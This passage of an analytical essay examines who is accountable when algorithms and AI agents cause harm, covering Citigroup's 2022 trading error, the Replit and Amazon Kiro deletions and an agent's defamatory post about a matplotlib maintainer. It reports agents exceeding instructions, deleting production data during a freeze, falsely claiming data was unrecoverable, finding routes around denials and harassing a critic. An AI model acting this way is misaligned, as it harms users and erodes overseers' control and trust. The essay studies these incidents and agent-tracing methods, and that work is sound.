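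Two teams should have noticed. The first was covering for the desk that normally monitored such orders, which was on scheduled leave and had handed over eight minutes before the warnings appeared. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it called other desks and searched the newswires for the cause. The second team used a system that had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

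The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while checking the firm's positions for another reason, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts. A broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30 per cent discount for settling.

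### What the regulators could establish

The pop-up appeared at 08:56, and the orders began to reach the trading system at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with both windows in 40 seconds at most. Reading all 711 warnings in that time would have meant reading almost 18 a second, or a full window every second, so the timestamps alone nearly prove that the trader did not read them all. It is harder to tell from them how careless this was, because a trader who sees long lists of overridable warnings every day may learn to dismiss them, which would be a form of automation complacency. The final window is stronger evidence against the trader, since it showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

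The FCA found that the algorithm had performed as Citigroup expected. It sold what the trader had told it to sell and spread the sale over the day, which left the trader time to notice the mistake. The regulators could reach this conclusion because they knew what the algorithm was supposed to do, which they could not have learned from a label such as VWAP-EQ-07.

Most of the criticism falls on the firm. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and the limit was $4 billion by the time of the error. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA concluded that one would have prevented the incident. The NTSB was less certain about the Tempe crash, finding only that an attentive operator would "likely" have avoided it. The FCA could be firmer because a $4 billion limit will always stop a $444 billion basket, while nobody can say exactly how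 a more attentive person would have reacted.

Other failings came to light because the firm had kept records of its controls over several years. In March 2020, because the pandemic had made markets volatile, the firm let prices move 15 per cent instead of 5 before its trading system suspended an order. It did not review this change until after the error. The PRA also found that equity derivatives traders had changed a size limit in another system 985 times in about a year without the required approval. Internal auditors and the PRA had repeatedly warned about weak trading controls.

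Both the PRA and the FCA fined only the firm, although the PRA called the trader's input mistake the "immediate cause". One reason they penalised the firm and not the trader is that the rules require a firm to have controls that prevent erroneous orders. A trader's typing error is therefore no defence for the firm, and the regulators did not have to divide the fault between trader and firm by percentage. Citigroup settled, however, so no court tested the findings, and the notices do not determine what the trader might owe the firm or what the firm might owe other investors.

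Even though it had exact times, the FCA wrote only that the sales "coincided" with the fall in the indices. Accurate timestamps can show that a sale came before a price movement, but a regulator also needs to estimate how the price would have moved without the sale.

The FCA did not visibly rely on the decision-maker labels in its reasoning. The trader chose to sell, so field 57 would presumably have carried the trader's code. Field 59 could have named either the algorithm, which timed the sales, or the trader, who had selected it, depending on the firm's criteria. Either way, the labels covered only the $1.4 billion of completed sales. The evidence about the mistaken entry, the warnings and the missing block was in Citigroup's own systems and documents, and the regulators needed their powers over the firm to obtain it.

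Identifying who was behind the orders wasn't the difficulty during the incident either. According to the PRA, the monitoring screen displayed the 284 alerts in a way that showed they were linked to a single desk and trader. The desk responsible for the screen was searching the newswires at the time.

### Where one label hides shared control

An earlier incident at the same firm shows how much one execution label can leave out. In May 2018 a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from another bank to Citigroup, which required Citigroup to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. A trader entered the trade and the trading system sent it to the exchange, which rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff on a monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares in time for the closing auction. They did not see the rejected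 sale until the auction had ended. Without a matching sale, the purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

The trader had not told the desk that the two orders belonged together, and the monitoring system did not link them. The trading system had no check for the exchange's size limit. The desk's staff did not know there should have been a matching sale when they made the purchase that moved the price. A report could name any one of them as responsible for the execution and still comply with the rules, but a reader who relied on it would misunderstand the incident.

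The same difficulty arises whenever people supervise an algorithm by intervening only in exceptional cases. The desk that monitored Citigroup's algorithms could release suspended orders back to the market. When an employee releases an order, the algorithm still chooses the time and size of each sale, but it would sell nothing more without the employee's decision. A single code cannot record both contributions. Two codes and a note of what each party decided would be more informative, but would complicate reports for the many trades in which nothing goes wrong. One code is probably enough for detecting market abuse, because regulators use it to decide where to begin their inquiries.

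### Why it works for trading, and what AI agents lack

Investment firms need a licence, and regulators can fine them, demand their internal records and order outside reviews. After the 2022 error, the PRA required Citigroup to undergo an independent review of its trading controls. But almost anyone can run an AI agent, and in most fields no authority has similar powers over the operator.

Regulators also receive the transaction reports routinely, before anyone has reason to dispute them. The FCA combines data from market participants and searches it for insider dealing and manipulation. The exchange and the other party also have records of a trade made on an exchange, and a regulator can match these using the exchange's transaction code. Where regulators provide samples of the data they hold, EU firms must regularly compare them with their own trading records and promptly report errors. By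 contrast, an AI agent's log usually stays with the operator or the developer, and when an agent deletes a file on its operator's computer, no other party has a matching record.

Trades are also easy to describe. A firm buys or sells a quantity of something at a price, so 65 standard fields can cover most of what a regulator wants to know, and a control can be as simple as a maximum value. An AI agent's actions are more varied, and the effect of each depends on its context. The same delete command can clear temporary files or destroy a company's only copy of its customer data. An operator can still block certain commands or require approval for them, but no single threshold would control an agent's actions the way a $4 billion limit would have controlled Citigroup's trades.

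Agents are also harder to identify. A trading firm assigns one identifier to each set of program code or strategy. Two agents built on the same AI model may behave quite differently because their operators have given them different instructions, tools and permissions, and a developer may update the model while both are in use. Naming only the model would therefore not identify an agent, just as naming a programming language would not identify a trading algorithm. The label would also have to identify the version and the instructions, and point to an authorisation record, which shows who allowed the agent to do what.

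Operators could borrow some of the trading rules without waiting for a regulator. They could decide in advance whom to name when an employee and an agent both contribute to an action, and have agents pass that name on when they hand work to other agents. These labels would be harder to verify than those on trades. A regulator could detect mislabeled orders by comparing a trading firm's reports with its records, but the operator may be the only one with the records needed to detect that an agent's actions were mislabeled.

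## AI coding agents at Replit and Amazon: user error or agent error

In July 2025 an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted the production database behind a customer's live app. That December, one of Amazon's cloud services was interrupted after engineers let an AI agent make changes. Citigroup's algorithm had sold what a trader told it to sell, but a coding agent chooses its own commands to achieve a goal. An operator can therefore truthfully say they never asked for a deletion, while the agent's developer can truthfully say the operator gave it the power to make one.

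### Replit: a deletion during a freeze

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an app by describing to Replit's agent what he wanted. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to freeze the code and came back to find that it had erased a database of business contacts. Dhaka Stream reports that the lost data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

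According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) quotes another version of the instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", from screenshots of the agent's apology. Lemkin's original messages would be better evidence of what he asked for and when. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, wrote that this "should never be possible" and acknowledged a problem with changes during a freeze.

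The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that the deletion could not be reversed, and he seems to have believed it. But Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes, as The Stack pointed out, and Masad said that the company had backups and a one-click restore. Replit recovered the data. A wrong answer like this can cause further damage, for example if the user starts rebuilding the data by hand on top of what could have been restored.

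| Entry | Replit, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Instruction given | Freeze; no changes without permission |
| Permission held | Enough access to delete production data |
| Action taken | Deleted the production database |
| Approval asked for | None, according to Lemkin |
| Warning shown | None reported before the deletion |
| Who holds the evidence | Replit, which hosted the app, the database and the agent; Lemkin has screenshots |

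According to Replit's documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint also discards the agent's "conversation context" since that checkpoint. A user who restores a lost database this way may therefore erase their own view of the conversation in which they declared the freeze. Unless Replit keeps a separate copy, screenshots may be the only remaining record of the instruction.

### Amazon: an interruption and a misconfigured role

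The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, published on 19 February 2026, cited four people familiar with the matter and reported a 13-hour interruption in mid-December to a system that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to explore their costs. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and Kiro determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although they normally would have. The article also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, and a senior employee called both outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

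Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption had affected only one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon attributed the problem to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

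| Entry | Amazon, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Instruction given | To resolve an issue, according to an employee; exact wording not public |
| Permission held | The engineer's, which Amazon called "broader than expected" |
| Action taken | Deleted and recreated the environment, according to the Financial Times' sources |
| Approval asked for | Kiro asks by default; whether it did so here is not public. No second person had to approve |
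| Warning shown | None reported |
| Who holds the evidence | Amazon, which makes Kiro, employs the engineers and runs the service |

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The engineer's role explains why a deletion could succeed, but not why Kiro chose to delete the environment or whether the engineer saw that choice before Kiro carried it out. Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default. That safeguard is separate from the role, since an engineer can have excessive permissions whether or not the agent asks before using them.

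The company's statements about the earlier disruption are harder to reconcile. It told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Its public reply called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be literally true if something went wrong without affecting AWS itself, but someone who read only the reply would probably conclude that nothing had happened.

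A similar argument followed in March, when Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica (2026) reports that a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, relays a CNBC report that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. Somebody may have removed the reference to correct a mistake or to protect a product that Amazon sells. The document's version history could show when it was removed, but probably not why.

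### Entries that would settle the question

Two of the six entries say little about whether the user allowed the action. The action itself is the same on either account, and so is the permission in the technical sense, because an agent can't delete something unless its access allows it. What matters is how it came to have that access and what people said, saw and refused along the way:

| Entry | Supports "the user allowed it" | Supports "the agent exceeded its task" |
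|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Names the deletion, or sets a task that requires it | Forbids the deletion, or sets a task that doesn't need it |
| Origin of the permission | Someone granted it for this task | The agent inherited it from a person's account |
| Approval | The person approved a request that stated what would be lost | The agent didn't ask, or its request hid the effect |
| Earlier refusals | None | A person or a control refused, and the agent found another route |
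| Warning | The person read it and went ahead | None, or false reassurance |

For Replit, the instruction and the missing approval both point to the agent. For Amazon, those are the entries that the public record lacks.

Refusals are easy to leave out of a log because they produce no action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, a reader can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a way around the policy. This matters because agents are designed to look for alternative routes after a denial, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions.

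In a third case, the table's entries point to user error. In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses, was using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to set up a new website. He wanted it to share infrastructure with his existing course platform, and the agent advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware. He was using Terraform, a program that lists the changes it would make to a system, then makes them on a second command. *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), an online discussion, quotes his admission that he let Claude Code run both steps instead of reviewing the plan himself. A setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real, and it erased the live platform along with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with Amazon's help and wrote that he had "over-relied on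 the AI agent".

Even here the agent contributed, since it ran the second command without noticing that the plan would destroy a live system. But the user had been warned about the shared setup and chose not to review the list of effects. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he calls the episode embarrassing because he teaches Terraform. His candour makes the case unusually clear, as McGee's did in the Key Largo case.

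Much less evidence is available about a deletion in September 2026. A developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but has since removed the post, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a testing environment and followed links into the live files as if they were ordinary folders. It also irrecoverably damaged the project's Git repository, which stored the files' history. If this account is right, the deletion happened because the agent misunderstood which files its command would affect, not because the user permitted it or the agent refused to obey. The command also destroyed some of the evidence, so records of an agent's actions should be kept where the agent cannot delete them.

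### Acting under a person's name

A cloud service normally logs which account or role issued a command. If an engineer and an agent share a role, the log entry for a deletion looks the same whoever ordered it. Amazon is right to argue that a person could have caused the same interruption by hand, but this doesn't help its case, because an investigator might be unable to tell from the service's log alone whether a person did.

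The speed of a deletion doesn't reliably show whether a person or an agent was responsible. A person can delete about 470 files a second with a single typed command, even though that rate suggests a machine. An investigator can compare the service's log with the agent's session log, which should list every command the agent issued, but only if the operator or developer hands over the session log.

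Banks face the same problem when customers give an agent their password, because the bank sees only a customer logging in. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that American banks are blocking such agents while they explore controlled access. The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own identity, linked to the person it acts for. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose report grew out of an international AI safety meeting in Singapore, include traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents. If an agent's identity isn't linked to a person, investigators would still have to find out who operated it. Even a linked identity establishes only whom the agent acted for, and that person may have authorised much less than the agent did.

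### What an approval proves

A record that the user clicked "approve" may be weaker evidence than it seems that they allowed the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests, up from the 93 per cent reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless.

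In a more direct test, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and they had less to lose in a test environment than in their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the human figure being low, because it published the results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But even if real users refused such commands three times as often, they would approve more than half of them.

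The two rates allow a rough estimate of what an approval is worth as evidence. Suppose that one request in 100 is dangerous, and that users approve 86.4 per cent of the dangerous ones and 97 per cent of the others. The share of dangerous requests among those they approve is then

0.01 × 0.864 ÷ (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

That share is barely below the 1 per cent before review. Among refused requests, the share of dangerous commands would be about 4.4 per cent, so a refusal is more informative than an approval. The two rates come from different groups of people, so the result depends on how comparable those groups are. Still, people would have to approve dangerous commands far less often for an approval to be strong evidence that a command is safe.

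Fatigue is one cause. In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 had used "Always Allow", formally the broadest consent a user can give, simply to get rid of requests. Only three said they read the requests carefully.

The approval requests are another cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" agrees to run a script that the request doesn't show. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in real products are a raw command on a single line.

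People behave differently when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. These rejections suggest that users read the plans, but they don't show that users spot dangers, because many are presumably about taste or method. Approving a plan that stated "delete the production database" would be much stronger evidence of consent than approving a command. It would still cover only what the plan stated, because approval "protects only the effects it is asked about" (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026).

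An approval proves that the agent stopped and that somebody had a chance to refuse. This is relevant to the duty to supervise, and an operator who approved a clearly worded deletion will find it hard to blame the developer. But a developer could also build an agent that makes hundreds of obscure requests and then blame the user for approving them, which would turn the user into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. An approval log should therefore record when each request appeared and when the user clicked, so that an investigator can tell, as with Citigroup's 711 warnings, whether the user had time to read it.

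Many future logs will contain no click from a user approving an action. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode by default, with a second AI model checking riskier actions in the user's place. The developer then supplies both the agent and its approver, which strengthens the argument that the developer shares control. Anthropic hasn't taken full responsibility for review, since it still advises users to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It examined the dangerous actions that an earlier version of the checker had missed and found that the checker had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change but had not mentioned overwriting its history.

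### The agent's own explanation

In an exchange quoted by Tom's Hardware after the deletion at Replit, Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent's answers described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". In 2026 the founder of PocketOS, writing as lifeof_jer, published a similar confession from a coding agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent had deleted his production database and its backups with a single command in nine seconds, and had then listed the safety rules it had broken.

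A language model generates these apparent admissions after the event, from the session so far and the question. It generally has no other record of what produced the earlier command. Lemkin's question already contained the accusation, which made an apology a likely continuation whatever the cause was. People often say they "panicked" to explain a sudden bad decision, but nothing in the exchange shows that anything like panic occurred. The Replit agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored, a much simpler question than why it ran the command.

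An agent's explanation can still provide leads. If an agent lists five rules, an investigator can check whether the user had set them and whether the commands broke them, just as investigators in Tempe checked Vasquez's account of what she had been doing. Reasoning that an agent wrote before acting is better evidence than a later apology because the outcome could not have influenced it, but it may also leave out what mattered. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its automated checker decides on an action, because the agent might argue persuasively that the user had implicitly agreed.

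### What an authorisation record would add

An authorisation record puts the missing entries in one place, and it has to exist before the action. Suppose an engineer called Priya Nair asks an agent to correct a wrong total on a billing page. Her company's record might read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | Agent 14, acting for Priya Nair |
| Task, in her words | "Fix the wrong total on the billing page" |
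| Limits | May edit billing code; may not delete anything in production; expires at 18:00 |
| Limits set by | Platform team |
| Request shown at 14:02:10 | Delete and recreate the billing environment |
| Effect shown | Billing page offline for several hours |
| Answer at 14:02:12 | Approved once, by Priya Nair |
| Result | Environment deleted at 14:02:15 |

On this record, no one is free of blame. The agent proposed something far beyond the task, and Nair approved it after two seconds even though the request described what it would do. The platform team had written a limit that the system did not enforce. A service log would have shown only that Nair's account deleted the environment at 14:02:15.

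A log that leaves out one kind of entry can be useless for answering a particular question. Nian and colleagues state this formally for rules that a program can check, such as "no deletion in production without approval". Checking a log against such a rule has three possible results: complied, violated or undecidable. The result is undecidable if the rule needs a certain field and none of the relevant steps in the log has it, however many events the log contains. Without the answer at 14:02:12, nobody could tell from the record whether Nair had approved the deletion.

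The company could also write a flattering record or change it afterwards. Hash chains can expose later changes, but they can't ensure that the original was accurate. Detailed approval requests also take time, and making them at every step will bring back the fatigue that made the clicks worthless. It makes more sense to record everything automatically and keep the requests for actions that are hard to undo.

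### Does granting access mean being in control?

Amazon's defence rests on the idea that whoever sets an agent's access is responsible for what the agent does with it. This makes practical sense, because a role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped Kiro from doing so, whatever it had decided. Bengio and colleagues likewise put least privilege first among their principles, meaning that an agent should have only the access its task requires.

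This shows who could have prevented the harm, but not that they ordered it. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked. An office that gives a cleaner a key has not authorised the cleaner to shred its files. Unlike the cleaner, an agent can't be held liable, so its share of the liability has to fall on the operator or the developer. California's AB 316 bars them from using the AI's autonomy as a defence.

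The user may also not be the one who granted the access. Replit's platform let the agent reach production data, and Masad conceded that it should not have, so by Amazon's principle most of the responsibility for that deletion lies with Replit. At Amazon, the engineer who ran Kiro may not have been the person who misconfigured the role. If the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", they may not have known what Kiro could do. The term "user error" could refer to either person's mistake, which obscures who was responsible.

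### Is a tool that ignores an instruction defective?

Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". He would have a strong argument under a consumer expectation test like the one in the Key Largo case, since an ordinary customer who declares a freeze expects it to hold. A developer might answer that a language model follows instructions only most of the time, and that an instruction typed into a chat can't block the model's actions. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst whom TechTarget quotes, calls AI guardrails "suggestions rather than hard boundaries". But a company that knows this has more reason to add a technical control that can block those actions. Replit did so after the incident by separating databases, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

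In a post that the same article reproduces, Lemkin wrote that he had been excited to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He therefore knew that Replit didn't reliably obey code freezes but kept working with live data, and a court could count that against him under comparative fault. The earlier failures also count against Replit if its records showed them, much as McGee's 23 strikeouts counted against both him and Tesla.

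The principle also works only for clear instructions, and many are vague. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic's automated checker treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. That default is sensible for irreversible actions, but it would be too strict as a general test of defects, because people use agents to avoid specifying every step.

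No public account mentions an instruction that Kiro ignored. If an engineer told it to repair the environment without saying how, the better argument against Kiro would be that it should have asked before deleting anything, and Amazon says Kiro asks by default. Amazon has not published the engineer's request or the list of approvals from that session, which would mostly settle what Kiro was told to do and whether it asked first.

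## The agent with an unknown owner: the matplotlib case

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. Shambaugh helps to maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that programmers download about 130 million times a month. Only the person who had set the agent running knew whose it was, whereas nobody disputed whose agents had caused the damage at Replit and Amazon.

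### The rejected code and the article

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and had an account on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's volunteers store and discuss their code. NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected* reports that on 10 February the agent submitted a change that benchmarks suggested would improve speed by about 36 per cent. The change addressed a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had written the task for beginners to practise on, and matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take responsibility for each contribution, so he rejected the change. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify the change, whoever submitted it.

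The agent answered with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of Shambaugh's four posts about the incident, quotes the article's claims that he had acted out of prejudice and insecurity to protect his "little fiefdom". The agent had gone through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information and presented invented details as facts. It later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent. The press coverage also needs care, because Ars Technica had to take down an article containing quotations from him that an AI tool had made up.

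Shambaugh called the article defamatory in his posts. In a 9 March interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said he did not consider it libellous, because the untrue parts did him no serious harm. He may therefore have had no claim. But the victim of a worse article would first have to find out whom to sue, which Shambaugh could not do.

### What the operator said

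The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared, in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces much of. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an agent on the user's own machine. The operator had given it separate accounts and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. Its standing task was to find and fix bugs and to blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

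The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication, and claimed to have told the agent afterwards only to "act more professional". As Shambaugh reproduces the statement, one line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is presumably missing, since the surrounding lines are denials. Still, the statement is the only first-hand account of the operator's instructions, and read literally, this line is an admission of having directed the agent's responses.

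The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent can edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not let anyone bully it. It did not mention attacking critics. The operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added, so either the operator or the agent could have written it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology to Shambaugh that begins with "If".

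### Did a person order the attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that an operator ordered or approved the article, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent.

Shambaugh's best-known evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. He found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the article eight hours in. This nearly rules out a person typing everything, but it is weak evidence that no person ordered the article, because an order takes only one message, which would not appear on GitHub. The agent also researched and posted two pieces of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have, in prose full of the habits of language models. This shows that a model wrote them, but not who, if anyone, asked for them.

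The agent's later behaviour is more informative. Someone who wanted to cause trouble would probably not have had the agent apologise, and would have been tempted to attack other maintainers too. The article also stayed online after the apology, which suggests nobody was looking after the blog. But an operator who had attracted more attention than they wanted might have ordered an apology and then kept quiet.

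On the other side, the operator could have sent the agent a message at any point in the 59 hours, and had good reason to play this down. The operator also stayed anonymous and waited six days, which does not suggest much remorse. Somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading. If that was the operator, there was a financial motive, though Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were more likely behind it. The agent commented that its operator had told it only after the incident to stop arguing with maintainers. In the same exchange it seemed to say that it had deployed itself, so its testimony is about as reliable as the Replit agent's confession. It also posted a copy of SOUL.md that matches the operator's except for some missing lines at the end. The match proves little, because the operator could post to the agent's blog and might have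 written both.

Shambaugh's estimate seems reasonable, but it is one person's judgement, and further analysis of the GitHub data would not change it much. He also argues that it hardly matters whether a person ordered the attack, because targeted harassment is now easy either way. He may be right about public policy, but the answer matters a good deal for fault, because a person who orders an attack intends the harm, while one who fails to supervise an agent is at most careless.

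The operator clearly bears some of the responsibility, even if their statement is entirely true. They told the agent to publish regularly and to answer critics without asking first, which amounts to waiving approval in advance. Requiring a person to read each post before publication would have prevented the harm with almost no effort.

### Where the missing records were

Whether the operator gave an order is undecidable in Nian and colleagues' sense, because the available log lacks the field that would answer the question. GitHub records the agent's public actions but not the operator's private messages. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) explains that OpenClaw stores all its data on the user's machine, with no central server. The operator therefore held the message history and the earlier versions of SOUL.md, and also had the most to lose from them.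 Even publishing them would not have settled the question, because the operator could have edited an ordinary log first.

In such a case, a lack of public evidence for a condition is only weak evidence that the condition was absent. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies 20 diagnostic questions about accountability to OpenClaw, using Shambaugh's account as one of three sources. It marks the conditions it could not find as "not detected" instead of absent, since they may exist in real deployments without leaving a public trace.

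Shambaugh told Weiss that finding the operator would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then one to Google, and then perhaps more. If the agent used a model hosted by a vendor, the vendor may also have records outside the operator's control. An agent sends the model the text it is working from, which normally includes its instructions and recent messages, and the vendor can log that text under a customer's account. Such logs could show who paid for the agent and whether anyone had asked it for an article about Shambaugh. But an outsider does not know which vendor to ask, and the vendor does not know which of its many sessions belongs to the agent.

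### Finding the account through a marker

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two. The victim reports the agent to an authority, which might be the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider. The search then has four steps:

1. The authority places a marker, which the paper calls a canary, in something the agent will read.
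2. It notes when the agent read the marker and sends the marker and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window for the marker.
4. A vendor that finds a match identifies the account. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or return the result to the authority for investigation or legal process.

The simplest marker is a unique string, such as an invented reference number. GitHub's abuse team could have put one in a reply to MJ Rathbun, which had scheduled tasks for checking mentions of its name. That might not have been necessary, because under the paper's method any sufficiently long passage of the agent's input also works if it is unique within the window. Shambaugh's comment closing the request could have served if the vendors still had their logs. Other people's AI tools may have read the same comment, but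 probably few did before the agent replied.

An operator who wants to hide can have a program rewrite all incoming text before the model sees it, which destroys a unique string. The paper then uses properties of the content instead, such as a caller's mood or a web page's layout. Each property is common, so the authority secretly draws a combination of them. If it draws 5 properties from a list of 30, there are 142,506 combinations. The vendor looks for sessions that contain at least a set number of the five, say three.

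An operator who knows the list of properties but not which five were drawn has to guess which ones to remove. Preventing a match requires removing at least three of the five. Removing a fixed 15 of the 30 properties from everything the agent reads would prevent a match only half the time, and the operator would have to remove 28 to be certain. The agent also needs the information these properties carry, so removing them makes it worse at its job.

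### How well the search worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on 200,000 synthetic conversations, on web pages from a public archive and on an agent that tried to break into 15 purpose-built practice websites. Unique strings worked almost perfectly when the operator was not hiding. The search recovered every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier that reached the model in the break-in tests. The weak point was that ordinary processing may remove a string before it reaches the model, for example when an agent summarises a page before reading it. Strings in visible text survived better than those in hidden fields.

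The results for combinations of five properties were more mixed:

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Break-in attempts | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted rewriting, the operator knew the list and altered every listed property it could find. This defeated the search in most conversations, probably because a short message expresses each property only once, while a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. Using nine properties instead of five helped. The operator could also make the agent ignore anything that contained too many listed properties, but at a stricter setting the agent discarded 84 per cent of ordinary conversations.

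Even the low false-match rates in the table would produce many false matches at a large vendor. If 100,000 conversations are active during the window, a rate of 1.5 per cent produces 1,500 false matches alongside the one correct session. The strictest setting that the paper highlights for conversations requires six of nine properties to match and has a false-match rate of 0.2 per cent. It would still produce 200 false matches, and it finds the correct session only 79 per cent of the time. Such a result can provide leads, but it would be wrong to suspend an account because of it.

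Repeating the search would help. If the authority placed fresh combinations on three occasions and false matches were independent, the expected number of innocent accounts matching all three times would be

100,000 × 0.015³ ≈ 0.3,

while the right account would match all three times in about 90 per cent of cases (0.964³). In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because some customers' ordinary conversations resemble the markers more than others'. The agent would also have to keep running on the same account, and MJ Rathbun's operator kept switching vendors.

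The tests used small open models, and no vendor searched its real logs. The paper acknowledges that the marked web pages and break-in sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The speed test for unique strings covered at most 13,000 sessions, although search time grew only in proportion to the number of sessions.

### When tracing fails

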